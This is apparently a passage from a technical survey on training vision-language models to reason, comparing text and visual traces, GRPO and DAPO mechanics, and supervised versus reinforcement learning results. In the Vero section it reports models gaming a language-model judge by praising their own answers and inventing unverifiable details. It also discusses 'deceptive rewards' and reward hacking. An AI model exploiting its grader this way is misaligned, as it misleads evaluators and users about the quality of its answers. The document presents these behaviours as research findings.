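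Text can therefore probably change a vision-language model's reasoning through its language model. But that language model has already learned from images, so Virgo doesn't show that slow thinking about images can come from text alone.

### Are text traces better than visual ones?

Virgo's comparison between text and visual traces is much weaker evidence than its before-and-after comparison, because the traces differed in more than the presence of an image. They came from different teachers and covered different problems. The text problems were mostly hard mathematics, whereas many of the visual questions needed little reasoning. Visual traces on harder problems might have worked just as well as the text traces.

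Du and colleagues varied the difficulty of their visual questions. They collected questions that the original model got wrong and had Virgo try each one five times. Questions it solved four or five times counted as medium, and those it solved two or three times counted as hard. Training on the medium and hard groups gave similar MathVision scores, 38.6% and 39.1%. But both groups also included the same 5,000 text traces, which gave 38.8% on their own, so the visual questions may have had little room to improve the score. A question can also be "hard" only because its picture is difficult to read, in which case it provides no extra practice in reasoning.

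Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *ReVisual-R1*, found direct evidence of the difference in difficulty. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on samples of 40,000 traces from two text datasets and two visual ones, including Vision-R1's, which DeepSeek-R1 had written from descriptions of images. The text traces brought substantial gains on both visual and text mathematics, while the visual traces brought only limited ones. The researchers then gave a sample of the questions to a stronger reasoning model. It solved 96% of the Vision-R1 questions, using 821 tokens on average, and 75% of those from DeepMath, one of the text datasets, using 8,208. The student trained on text traces had therefore seen both more text and harder problems, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. Chen and colleagues attribute the result to the visual datasets' lack of complexity, and they used only text for the supervised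 stage of their final model.

The same difficulty affects *LMM-R1* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2025), which used reinforcement learning instead of traces. It trained one copy of Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 40,000 text mathematics problems and another on 65,000 questions with images. The text-trained copy did better on OlympiadBench (15.6% to 11.8%), and the image-trained copy did better on MathVista (64.2% to 61.4%) and on MMStar, a general visual test (58.8% to 55.2%). *LMM-R1* reports a higher average over five visual benchmarks for the text-trained copy (39.4 to 38.7), but the five scores it lists for the image-trained copy average 39.6, so the two were about equal.

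Response lengths again suggest that the image questions were easier. During training on images, responses shrank from about 150 tokens to under 80, while during training on text they grew from about 600 to 800. The researchers think the model learned to identify what was in the picture and answer almost immediately.

Text training also made the LMM-R1 model worse at reading questions from an image. On the MathVerse version that puts the whole question in the picture, its accuracy fell from 28.4% to 25.0%. A second stage of reinforcement learning, on 15,000 geometry problems with diagrams, raised it to 36.7%. The geometry stage alone gave only 27.0%. This is good evidence for training on text first and images second, although the two-stage model also had more training in total. Supervised distillation was less successful at this size. When Zhang and colleagues distilled a text-only reasoner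 into the three-billion-parameter model, using the same 40,000 text problems, the model became significantly worse, much as the small Virgo had on MMMU.

Two other projects are sometimes relevant to the argument for text but do not isolate its effect. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RedStar*, had the text-only QwQ write solutions to problems from GeoQA, a geometry dataset whose wording often gives much of the necessary information. They then trained InternVL2-8B on about 3,700 of these solutions. The teacher never saw a picture, but the student saw the diagrams throughout its training. What the experiment does test is the length of the reasoning, since the researchers also trained the same model on a similar number of short solutions:

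| InternVL2-8B | GeoQA | MathVista geometry | Geometry3K |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 48.6 | 65.8 | 26.5 |
| Short solutions | 52.8 | 65.2 | 29.7 |
| Long solutions | 64.0 | 75.8 | 33.6 |

Long solutions were better on all three tests, including the two that used other collections of problems. So a teacher model that can't process images may still write useful traces about diagrams, at least if the text describes the diagrams well.

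The other project is a ten-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company StepFun. According to StepFun's *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026), the first supervised stage used nine text examples for every one with images, to build a "strong logical and linguistic foundation", and the second used equal numbers. The first stage took about 190 billion tokens and the second 36 billion. The finished model scored 70.8% on MathVision, over ten points more than Qwen3-VL's eight-billion-parameter reasoning model. But it is hard to tell from its scores how much the text-heavy stage helped, because the model also went through extensive reinforcement learning and StepFun published no test that changed the share of text. Its published ablations, which remove or replace one part of a system at a time, cover the image encoder, the optimizer and one feature of the architecture.

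More recently, *Text-Centric Post-Training for Omni-Modal Reasoning* (2026) reported results for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which processes sound and video as well as images, on a test that requires many rounds of tool use. Supervised training and reinforcement learning on text alone raised the model's score from 3.6 to 13.1, almost the same as the 13.3 it reached after training on all the media together. The text included examples of agents using tools, so the model may have gained as much from learning to use tools as from learning to reason.

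### The same task in words and in pictures

A fair test would present the same problems as text and as images. *Unveiling the Compositional Ability Gap in Vision-Language Reasoning Model* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) builds such a test from two simple tasks. In one, the model adds up the areas of several shapes, and in the other, it finds which shape on a grid is closest to a given one. Each task has a text version that describes the shapes and a visual version that shows them.

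The researchers trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL on 4,000 text examples of each task, with reasoning traces. The seven-billion-parameter model then scored 99.8% on the text version of the grid task, but only 4.2% on the visual version and 16.2% on the visual version of the area task. Reinforcement learning on the same text gave 5.2% on the visual grid task and 28.0% on the visual area task. Supervised training on the images themselves brought the model to about 90% on the visual grid task, so the task was learnable.

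These results seem to contradict Virgo's, probably because the models were limited by different things. The untrained model also scored only about 5% on the visual grid task, which suggests it could not locate the shapes reliably. Practice at comparing written positions would not fix that. Virgo's base model could already read many of the diagrams in its benchmarks but often failed at the mathematics. The tasks in these experiments are also narrow and artificial, and 8,000 examples of two simple procedures are a poor substitute for thousands of varied, difficult problems.

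Training on text first can still help when images are available, at least in reinforcement learning. When Li and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the three-billion-parameter model on the visual grid task, it scored 49.6% without earlier text training and 64.4% with it. In supervised training, where the traces already show the method, starting with text made little difference and slightly lowered the larger model's score, from 91.8% to 89.6%. The researchers suggest that text helps in reinforcement learning because the model otherwise has to discover the method from rewards for the final answer alone.

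## How does reinforcement learning train a model to reason about images?

Reinforcement learning rewards a model's own successful attempts. It has improved vision-language models on many tasks whose answers a program can check, including geometry, charts and counting. It is less clear whether this training also teaches them to reflect on their reasoning, as it seemed to do for DeepSeek's R1-Zero.

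### One GRPO update

Most of this research uses GRPO (group relative policy optimization) or a close variant. Take the earlier triangle question, whose answer is 70°.

1. The model writes a group of rollouts, here eight. The sampling is random, so the rollouts differ.
2. A program compares each final answer with the stored one. A correct rollout gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. Suppose three of the eight are correct.
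3. The algorithm turns each reward r into an "advantage" A, which measures how much better a rollout did than its group:

   Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

   The mean is 3/8 = 0.375 and the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625), or about 0.484. Each correct rollout gets (1 − 0.375) / 0.484 ≈ +1.29, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.375) / 0.484 ≈ −0.77.
4. The algorithm adjusts the model's weights to increase this objective, where G is the number of rollouts and nᵢ is the number of tokens in rollout i:

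   J = (1/G) Σᵢ (1/nᵢ) Σₜ min[ ρᵢₜ Aᵢ , clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ ] − β KL

The ratio ρᵢₜ is the updated model's probability for token t divided by the token's probability when the model generated the rollout. At the first step every ratio is 1, so the gradient for each token is the supervised training gradient multiplied by the advantage. GRPO is therefore a lot like fine-tuning a model on its own responses, with positive weights on the correct ones and negative weights on the wrong ones.

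The clip limits how much the objective can gain from changing any one token's probability. With ε = 0.2, a token that starts at a probability of 0.50 adds nothing more to the objective once it rises above 0.60 in a correct rollout or falls below 0.40 in a wrong one. The clip matters because researchers often take several gradient steps on the same batch of rollouts. *DAPO* (2025), which presents a widely used variant of GRPO from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, takes sixteen. It also notes that the clip is strictest for unlikely tokens, since a token at 0.01 can only rise to 0.012. DAPO raises the upper limit from 0.2 to 0.28 so that unlikely tokens can gain more probability.

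The last term, the KL penalty, increases as the model's token probabilities move away from those of a frozen reference copy, and β sets its weight. Many researchers now leave it out, since a model that is learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point. *MM-Eureka* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2025) compared training with and without the penalty on visual problems. Even with a small penalty (β = 0.01), the model's responses kept getting shorter, and its reward peaked slightly lower.

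Every token in a rollout has the same advantage, so the update does not distinguish good steps from bad ones. If the model misread the tick marks in one rollout but still reached the correct answer, 70°, by luck, the update makes the misreading more probable along with the rest of that rollout. Misreadings usually lead to wrong answers, so this should mostly cancel out over many rollouts, but it makes the training signal noisy.

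### Questions that teach nothing

If all eight rollouts are correct, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The question then contributes nothing to the update, even though the model used computing time to generate eight responses. This almost never happens with a question that the model solves half the time, but if the model solves a question only 5% of the time, all eight rollouts will fail about two-thirds of the time. When exactly one rollout succeeds, it gets an advantage of +2.65, about twice that of the successes in the triangle example.

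The problem can grow during training as the model becomes more consistent. When Wang and colleagues trained the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL for VL-Rethinker, the share of questions with non-zero advantages fell from about 40% to under 20% within 256 gradient steps, a decline they call "vanishing advantages".

One remedy is to remove unhelpful questions before training. Meng and colleagues had their starting model try each question eight times and dropped those it always or never solved. This and a filter for hard-to-check answers reduced the set from 75,514 questions to 54,931. Training on unfiltered questions was very unstable. In *MMVistaReason*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2026) also keep only questions that the model solves between one and seven times out of eight, and they select a separate set for each model size. However, a question that is useful at the start of training may not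 stay useful for long.

DAPO filters during training instead. Its "dynamic sampling" discards questions whose sampled answers are all correct or all wrong, and keeps drawing new ones until the batch is full. This raised a 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a text-only exam, from 42% to 50%. The gain was the largest from any of several changes that together improved on plain GRPO's 30%, though the researchers added the changes one after another, so the order may have affected the size of each gain. Meng and colleagues also tried filtering during training, but their model barely improved. They suspect that varying batch sizes made the updates unstable, a problem DAPO avoids by refilling the batch.

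*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticizes dynamic sampling for discarding most of the hardest questions, which concentrates training on those of medium difficulty. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) keeps DAPO's dynamic sampling but gives extra weight to rare correct rollouts on hard questions.

Wang and colleagues store rollouts with non-zero advantages in a buffer and reuse them to fill the gaps in later batches. They choose each rollout with a probability proportional to |A|^α, where A is its advantage and α is a constant. With α = 1, a lone success among eight rollouts is seven times as likely to be chosen as any one of the failures. They clear the buffer after every 1,024 questions, so the reused rollouts never come from a much older version of the model.

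They tested their changes on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. EMMA is another test of reasoning about images. The last row adds forced rethinking, a second technique that trains the model to review its first answer.

| Training | MathVista | MathVerse | MathVision | MMMU-Pro | EMMA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (published scores) | 68.2 | 46.3 | 25.1 | 36.9 | 21.5 | 39.6 |
| Plain GRPO | 70.9 | 51.4 | 26.0 | 38.8 | 26.2 | 42.7 |
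| With filtering | 72.0 | 50.0 | 28.5 | 40.0 | 26.9 | 43.5 |
| With filtering and replay | 72.4 | 53.2 | 29.8 | 40.9 | 29.5 | 45.2 |
| With forced rethinking too | 74.9 | 54.2 | 32.3 | 41.7 | 29.7 | 46.6 |

Replay added about twice as much as filtering. The filtering did not refill the batch, so this comparison does not test replay against DAPO's full method.

### Checking answers about images

Early projects mostly rewarded short answers to mathematical questions. Sarch, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Vero*, cover a much wider range of visual tasks and need ten kinds of check, including these:

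| Answer | Check |
|---|---|
| A word or name, such as the species of a bird | Exact match, after standardizing the text |
| Multiple choice | The letter matches |
| A number or formula | The values are equal, even if written differently |
| Boxes around objects | The boxes overlap enough with the true ones |
| A click on a screen | The point is inside the correct region |
| A response with set constraints, such as a length limit | The share of constraints it meets |
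| An open-ended description | A language model gives a score from 1 to 10 |

Rewarding a model for predicting boxes that overlap the true ones trains its perception directly. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the true box is 100 pixels square and the model's box is the same size but 20 pixels too far right. They share 8,000 square pixels and cover 12,000, so the IoU is 0.67. At 40 pixels too far right, it would be 0.43. Vero matches the predicted boxes to the true ones as well as possible and uses a threshold of 0.5, so only the first box would count as a match.

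Most projects add a format reward for putting the reasoning and the answer in separate marked sections, so that the program can find the answer. Vero weights accuracy at 0.8 and format at 0.2, and subtracts a penalty when a response approaches the maximum length. If all eight answers to a hard question are wrong but only some have the right format, the format reward makes the advantages nonzero, and the update teaches only the format.

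Guessing is also a problem here, because a lucky guess on a multiple-choice question earns the full reward. Sarch and colleagues excluded datasets of two-option questions for this reason. Meng and colleagues excluded all multiple-choice questions and proofs because their program could not check them reliably.

Captions, open-ended descriptions and ordinary conversation about a picture also lack a simple automatic check, because many different responses can be good. Leaving them out of training can make a model much worse at them. When Sarch and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B only on the other kinds of task, its score for captioning and following instructions fell from 64.8 to 26.8, because it began to give terse answers to everything. Better prompts and answer formatting raised the score to 47.7. It reached 70.6 only after the researchers added open-ended tasks to the training and used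 a language model to judge the responses.

The model then learned to exploit the judge. In early runs, it praised its own answers with sentences like "This satisfies all requirements". It also invented precise details, including color codes and a "15px vertical gap" between two fields on a login page. The judge was a text-only model, so it could not check these details against the image. Sarch and colleagues told the judge to give the lowest score to any response that evaluated itself, and they report that strict instructions like this solved the problem. However, an instruction against self-praise would not by itself catch an invented measurement.

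Rewards can also be misleading when the check works properly. In *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) trained models with GRPO on 5,000 and 10,000 questions. In both cases the reward kept rising while accuracy on We-Math declined, a pattern they call "deceptive rewards". The models may simply have been overfitting to a small set of questions.

### The search for an "aha moment"

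As R1-Zero's responses grew longer during training, the model began to interrupt and correct itself, though it had been given no examples of this behavior. In one case it wrote, "That's an aha moment I can flag here." In early 2025 several groups tried to reproduce this behavior with images, at first with little success. R1-V, by Chen, Li and colleagues, applied GRPO to tasks such as counting objects, but its responses got shorter and it had no aha moments, according to a comparison in *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025).

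Zhou and colleagues thought the starting model was the problem. R1-V had started from an instruction-tuned model, which had already learned a style of answering. They instead trained their model, VisualThinker, from the pre-trained Qwen2-VL-2B for 1,500 steps on synthetic scenes, with questions about position, depth and the number of objects. Responses first became shorter because training suppressed the pre-trained model's tendency to write web page code. They then grew steadily longer, and the model began to write things like "But wait! I can think of something else."

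Accuracy on CVBench, a set of 2,638 questions about similar skills in real images, rose from 31.38% to 59.47%. But most of this increase probably came from learning to give a usable answer. On depth questions, which ask which of two objects is closer to the camera, guessing would score about 50%, but the untrained model scored 0.16%. Training raised this to 54.16%, only slightly better than guessing. On counting questions, which the untrained model could already answer, accuracy rose only from 54.69% to 59.64%. A later version of the paper, *VisualThinker*, reports a CVBench score of 70.58% after adding a small amount of cold-start data.

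In MM-Eureka, Meng and colleagues trained larger models on mostly mathematical questions. Responses grew longer in both an instruction-tuned model with eight billion parameters and a pre-trained one with 38 billion. The smaller model's average over five mathematics tests rose from 31.3 to 33.0. The larger model's rose from 40.0 to 44.7, mostly because it improved on OlympiadBench and on the researchers' own set of school problems, which resembled its training data. Its MathVision score fell by a point. A pre-trained model with eight billion parameters did not train stably, so Zhou and colleagues' recipe does not work for every small model.

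Meng and colleagues also describe a "visual aha moment". In one example, the model flags a conflict between its result and its earlier reading of the image, then rechecks the image and corrects itself. Rechecking can fix a misreading but can't recover a detail that the encoder missed, because the visual tokens stay the same. The paper gives examples of this behavior but no count of how often it helped.

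When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL with reinforcement learning, its accuracy improved, but it did not naturally start reasoning at greater length or checking its own work. Meng and colleagues report that responses became shorter in R1-Multimodal-Journey, an earlier project on geometry problems. The projects used different models and questions, so it is hard to say why MM-Eureka's responses grew longer and these did not.

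Wang and colleagues' solution was forced rethinking. They take some of the model's finished rollouts, append a phrase that prompts it to verify, correct or question its answer, and have it continue. For each question, they keep up to two extended responses that end in a correct answer and train the model to imitate them with an ordinary supervised loss. The technique therefore combines reinforcement learning with supervised training on the model's own correct responses.

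This raised the seven-billion-parameter model's average from 45.2 to 46.6. The 72-billion-parameter VL-Rethinker scored 80.4% on MathVista and 44.9% on MathVision, compared with 74.8% and 38.1% for the original Qwen model. The trained model also learned to rethink selectively, much more often on some benchmarks than on others. When the researchers forced the model without this training to rethink every answer, it sometimes replaced correct answers with wrong ones, and its MathVision score improved by a relative 2.5%, compared with 8.5% for VL-Rethinker. The researchers did not test the extra supervised training without the trigger phrases, so some of VL-Rethinker's advantage may come from that training rather than the rethinking.

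### Do longer responses mean better reasoning?

Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that neither longer responses nor aha moments are necessary for higher accuracy, although they questioned whether a replication without them was valid. Applying GRPO to the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2-VL-2B raised its CVBench score from 55.64% to 66.03%, well above VisualThinker's 59.47%. The trained model's reasoning was short and had almost no content. Asked which of two objects was closer, it wrote that it would measure the distance from the camera to each object, and then answered. When Zhou and colleagues rewarded length directly, the responses grew substantially longer but accuracy hardly changed.

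Some of the growth in length may come from the GRPO formula. The objective divides each rollout's contribution by its number of tokens, so a token in a wrong response of 2,000 tokens gets only a tenth of the penalty of one in a wrong response of 200. This discourages long wrong responses less than short ones. DAPO reports that the method let gibberish and repetition persist in very long responses, and it weights every token equally instead. Zhou and colleagues used the original formula.

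Reflection phrases are not a reliable sign either. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) cites earlier work that found self-reflection at "epoch 0", before reinforcement learning had begun, so training may only make an existing behavior more frequent. *AhaPro* (2026) compared ways of detecting real moments of insight in reasoning about rebus puzzles, using the F1 score, which penalizes both misses and false alarms. Looking for simple reflection phrases scored 65.3%, while criteria that also considered the quality of the new answer and its fit with the evidence scored 80.3%.

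*The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) followed text-only models through GRPO training and found that they changed direction in only about 6% of their reasoning traces, generally without improving accuracy. This may understate the value of reflection if models change direction mostly on hard problems. Prompting the models to reconsider when they were uncertain did raise accuracy. Together with VL-Rethinker's results, this suggests that a second attempt can help when the first is likely to be wrong. To show that reflection helps, researchers need to compare accuracy with and without it, because the word "wait" in a trace is weak evidence of a benefit.

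### Vero

How much reasoning is useful also depends on the task. Vero's training set has 600,000 examples from 59 datasets, divided equally among six categories. Sarch and colleagues trained a separate copy of Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct on each category and measured the length of its reasoning. They also trained one copy on the full mixture.

| Category | Words of reasoning, trained on this category alone | Change in score, trained on the full mixture |
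|---|---|---|
| Spatial reasoning and actions | 1,983 | +4.6 |
| Charts and text in images | 1,593 | +8.3 |
| Mathematics and science | 1,576 | +6.7 |
| Captions and instructions | 414 | +5.3 |
| Locating and counting objects | 125 | +4.9 |
| Knowledge and recognition | 76 | +1.5 |

Locating and counting objects improved about as much as spatial reasoning, with reasoning only a sixteenth as long. Backtracking was most common in the model trained on mathematics and science. A model that reasons briefly about where an object is may therefore be reasoning as much as the task requires.

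Training on the mixture raised Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct's average score across 30 benchmarks from 60.7 to 66.1. Qwen's reasoning model of the same size scored 62.3. Four other models that had already been post-trained gained between 2.9 and 4.9 points. The pre-trained Qwen3.5-9B-Base gained 12.9 points and reached 73.0, with no supervised stage before reinforcement learning.

The choice of algorithm made little difference. In a shorter test on five categories, GRPO and DAPO both averaged 54.3, and GSPO, a variant that computes the probability ratio over the whole response instead of token by token, averaged 54.7. The choice of training questions mattered much more. Training Qwen2.5-VL-7B on any single category except captions and instructions lowered its captions and instructions score by 16 to 36 points. Training it on a mixture with the same total number of examples raised its scores on all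 six categories.

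## Given the same questions, which method gives higher accuracy?

Neither method is reliably better. In 2025 two groups trained the same four Qwen models with both methods and came to opposite conclusions. Reinforcement learning gave similar results in both studies, but supervised training made the models much worse in one and better in the other. The studies used very different reasoning traces and tests, and nobody has isolated which difference mattered most.

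### Chen and colleagues: supervised training does harm

Chen, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *SFT or RL?*, built the VLAA-Thinking dataset in six steps.

1. They collected about 203,000 questions from existing datasets on synthetic scenes, mathematics, scientific figures, documents and photographs.
2. GPT-4o wrote a detailed caption for each image. For some datasets the researchers added other information, such as the instructions that had generated a synthetic scene.
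3. DeepSeek-R1 read the caption and the question and wrote a reasoning trace with an answer.
4. Another language model edited the trace, replacing phrases like "the caption suggests" with "the image suggests".
5. A language model compared R1's answer with the stored one, and the researchers discarded traces that did not match.
6. They divided the rest into 126,413 examples for supervised training and 25,195 for reinforcement learning. Traces with phrases such as "wait" or "double-check" went to the reinforcement learning set, on the theory that R1 rechecks itself more on harder questions.

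The supervised and reinforcement learning sets share no questions, so this was not a comparison on the same questions. The reinforcement learning set is also more mathematical, with about 60% of its questions coming from the mathematical sources, compared with 20% of the supervised examples. The researchers tested the models on six benchmarks of mathematical and logical reasoning.

Qwen2.5-VL-3B averaged 31.8 on those benchmarks before training. Supervised training on 25,000 examples lowered its average to 21.6, and training on all 126,000 lowered it to 12.7. Across all four models, scores fell by about 32% with the smaller set and 47% with the full set. The seven-billion-parameter models lost nearly as much as the smaller ones. GRPO alone improved three of the models by 2.4 to 3.7 points and barely changed the weakest, Qwen2-VL-2B, which went from 20.5 to 20.3.

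Adding a supervised stage before GRPO also lowered scores. The instruction-tuned Qwen2-VL-7B scored 32.5 after GRPO alone and 19.8 after both stages. The pre-trained version scored 30.7 and 25.7. The average drop across the two versions is 8.9 points. The preprint's introduction gives it as 12.7%, but that figure is the instruction-tuned model's drop in points. In another test, with Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a supervised stage of only 5,000 examples cut the final results by 13.5% on average.

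Chen and colleagues blame "pseudo reasoning paths". They think the supervised models imitate the style of R1's reasoning, including its hesitations and self-checks, without reasoning well. The models' traces are long, tentative and often wrong. The rewards during GRPO partly fit this explanation. A model first trained on 10,000 traces started with a reward of about 0.20 and finished at about 0.35, while a model without that training rose from 0.05 to 0.5.

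The evidence for this explanation is thin. The researchers give examples of pseudo reasoning but don't measure how common it is. Their results suggest that copied self-checks were not the main problem. Training on the 126,000-example set lowered scores the most, even though the researchers meant that set to exclude traces with reflective phrases. Their filter may have been imperfect, since one of the examples they print contains "Wait". Training on 55,000 traces that did contain such phrases gave 21.3, almost the same as the 21.6 from 25,000 traces selected from the 126,000.

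The abstract of the version published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* is milder than the preprint's. The preprint's abstract centers on the claim that supervised training undermines later reinforcement learning and locks models into "imitative, rigid reasoning modes". In the published abstract, Chen and colleagues lead with the direct comparison and call reinforcement learning "significantly more effective". They now say that a minimal amount of supervised data is enough, and that it can help models that struggle to follow reasoning instructions. They still report that combining the methods is harmful, but as one of several further findings.

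### Yu and colleagues: supervised training usually helps

*Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, the December 2025 study by Yu and colleagues, used the same four models. Its questions came from 13 datasets, mostly on geometry, charts and school science. Two vision-language models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B, generated the reasoning traces with access to the images. The researchers kept the traces with correct answers, which left about 50,000 examples for supervised training. The reinforcement learning set had about 30,000 questions from the same source, so the two training sets match more closely than in VLAA-Thinking, but not exactly.

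The table gives averages over MathVista, MathVision, MathVerse and We-Math, with the weakest model first.

| Model | Untrained | Supervised | GRPO | DAPO | Supervised, then GRPO | Supervised, then DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 30.3 | 33.0 | 31.4 | 31.0 | 34.7 | 38.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 39.1 | 47.7 | 45.7 | 47.0 | 50.2 | 50.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 41.5 | 49.6 | 47.8 | 49.7 | 51.2 | 51.3 |
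| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 48.9 | 53.6 | 54.2 | 56.0 | 55.2 | 55.9 |

Supervised training beat GRPO by about two points on the three weaker models and lost by 0.6 points on the strongest. DAPO beat GRPO on three of the four models. It tied with supervised training on Qwen2.5-VL-3B and scored 2.4 points higher on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Adding a supervised stage before reinforcement learning raised accuracy in seven of eight cases and made no real difference in the eighth.

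The margins between the methods are small and uneven. GRPO scored higher than supervised training on We-Math for all four models. On Qwen2-VL-2B, supervised training leads only because of MathVerse, where it scored 29.0% and GRPO scored 21.8%. The study reports one score per setting, so a gap of a point or two might not reappear in a second training run.

Yu and colleagues conclude that supervised training suits weak models and that reinforcement learning scales better with strong ones. They argue that nearly all of a weak model's rollouts are wrong, so GRPO has little to learn from. That is plausible for Qwen2-VL-2B, which barely improved. But among the other three models, the gain from GRPO did not grow with model strength (6.6, 6.3 and 5.3 points). The gain from supervised training varied more, from over eight points for the two weaker ones to under five for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. That model was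 also one of the two teachers, so it was trained partly on its own outputs and probably had less to gain. A stronger teacher might have reversed the result, but the researchers didn't try one.

With 1,000 to 5,000 examples, supervised training was ahead of GRPO on every model and benchmark tested. With 10,000 to 20,000, GRPO kept improving while supervised training leveled off or got slightly worse. Supervised training on 2,000 examples did about as well as GRPO on 20,000, though each of the 2,000 came with a full derivation from a teacher.

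The small datasets probably also explain part of the study's "deceptive rewards", where accuracy on We-Math and MathVerse fell while the training reward kept rising. In the data experiments, GRPO ran for 200 steps of 512 questions regardless of dataset size, so a model with 5,000 questions would have seen each one about 20 times. That repetition could produce the pattern without the reward hacking that Yu and colleagues describe. Models that had a supervised stage before GRPO ended with lower rewards and mostly better test accuracy.

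### Where the two studies disagree

Both groups tested Qwen2-VL-7B on MathVista and MathVision, so some of their results can be compared directly.

| Training of Qwen2-VL-7B | MathVista, Chen | MathVista, Yu | MathVision, Chen | MathVision, Yu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6 | 59.4 | 19.2 | 19.0 |
| GRPO | 59.6 | 61.9 | 19.8 | 22.3 |
| Supervised, then GRPO | 43.7 | 68.7 | 14.7 | 24.9 |

The untrained and GRPO scores are within a few points of each other. With a supervised stage, the gap on MathVista is 25 points. The cause is therefore very likely in the supervised stage, or in how the tests handled the kind of response it taught.

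One possible explanation is that R1 generated the traces in VLAA-Thinking from captions, without the images, and was prompted to answer as if it could see them. In one example, a question about a scatter plot involves a laser wavelength of 1030 nm. R1 writes that the red dots are "probably" the 1030 nm data because red marked that wavelength in the neighboring panel. The caption presumably left out the legend. R1's guess was correct, so the trace passed the answer check and could teach a student model to guess too.

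*OpenVLThinker* independently supports this explanation, reporting that distilling the reasoning of text models into vision-language models often makes them worse because the traces are imprecise about what the image shows. But training on Vision-R1's traces, which were made in a similar way, lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score by only about five points and improved a Llama model. Vision-R1's descriptions may have suited the task better, since the model that wrote them had the question and the answer, whereas the model used for VLAA-Thinking was prompted only for a thorough general caption.

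Yu and colleagues compared traces from the Qwen family with traces from another source, and the outside traces caused larger losses. They measured this only on general visual benchmarks, so the effect of the traces' source on mathematical accuracy is still a conjecture.

The selection of examples may also have mattered. Chen and colleagues chose their 25,000 examples by keeping the traces with the highest perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, because hard examples might teach more. But a trace can also be hard to predict because it is garbled or wrong. Yu and colleagues' traces came from models closely related to the students, so they were probably much easier for the students to predict. Neither group compared its selection with a random sample. Selection can't be the whole explanation, because the full 126,000 examples did even more harm.

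A text-only experiment suggests that training a model on traces unlike its own writing is not necessarily a problem. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with one correct trace per question. Traces from a larger model, Qwen3-14B, raised its average on five mathematics tests from 42.7 to 50.3. Traces from a copy of Qwen2.5-7B that had been through reinforcement learning, which were closer to the model's own writing, raised it to 51.3. The source of the traces made little difference in mathematics but mattered more in other subjects.

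Chen and colleagues also had trouble with the VLAA-Thinking training itself. When they trained Qwen2-VL-7B on the 25,000 examples, the loss spiked and the model collapsed, so they repeated the run until the loss curve looked normal. In a recent survey of supervised fine-tuning, Yu and colleagues suggest that poor generalization after supervised training may reflect unfavorable training conditions rather than an inherent limit of the method. Lin and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B on 1.8 million traces and its average score rose by more than seven points, so Chen and colleagues' heading "More SFT Data, Worse Performance" is not a general rule.

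Finally, the tests differed. Chen and colleagues stopped every response at 800 new tokens, so a model that had learned to reason at R1's length could be cut off before it answered and marked wrong, even if its reasoning was good. They don't report how often this happened. They also used We-Math's strict score, under which the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B gets 36.2, compared with 62.7 in Yu and colleagues' evaluation. We-Math was one of the benchmarks where Chen and colleagues' supervised models collapsed most.

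Yu and colleagues used a second language model to find the answer in an untrained model's response, but for trained models they took whatever was between the answer tags. This could slightly understate the gains from training, but it should not affect which method is more accurate, because it applies to both equally.

### How a length limit can change the winner

In a newer paper, *PRFT*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of unfinished responses directly. They trained copies of Qwen3.5-4B on multiple-choice questions about scientific figures. The standard supervised run used finished, correct reasoning traces that Qwen3.5-27B wrote for 6,656 questions. They trained other copies with GRPO or DAPO. In testing, every model could write up to 12,000 tokens. The researchers scored the results twice, first counting unfinished responses as wrong, and then forcing the model to choose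 an option when it reached the limit.

| Training of Qwen3.5-4B | Responses finished | Accuracy | Accuracy with forced answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9% | 61.0% | 73.2% |
| Supervised | 86.4% | 68.0% | 73.9% |
| GRPO | 96.5% | 70.0% | 71.2% |
| DAPO | 98.4% | 71.5% | 72.0% |

Reinforcement learning gives higher accuracy with normal scoring, but supervised training does better when the models are forced to answer. Even the untrained model then beats both of the models trained with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning had mainly taught this model to finish its responses. Some of the forced answers must be lucky guesses, but about 43% of the supervised model's unfinished responses were right, well above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

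The teacher often found what it needed in the figure early on but kept rechecking until it ran out of tokens, and the supervised model learned the same habit. Zhang and colleagues cut the teacher's long traces at 3,072 tokens, added the answer, and kept only those whose first part already pointed to the right option. Supervised training on these shortened traces gave 74.7% accuracy with normal scoring, more than three points above DAPO, so editing the traces was enough to reverse the ranking of the two methods.

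Which method scores higher also depends on the test. On MathVista, the standard supervised model scored 78.1% and the DAPO model 75.0%. On 304 MathVision problems, the DAPO model scored 54.0% and the supervised model 46.7%, but the supervised model finished only 57% of its responses. *The Synergy Dilemma of Long-CoT SFT and RL* also found that supervised training on long traces makes models verbose.

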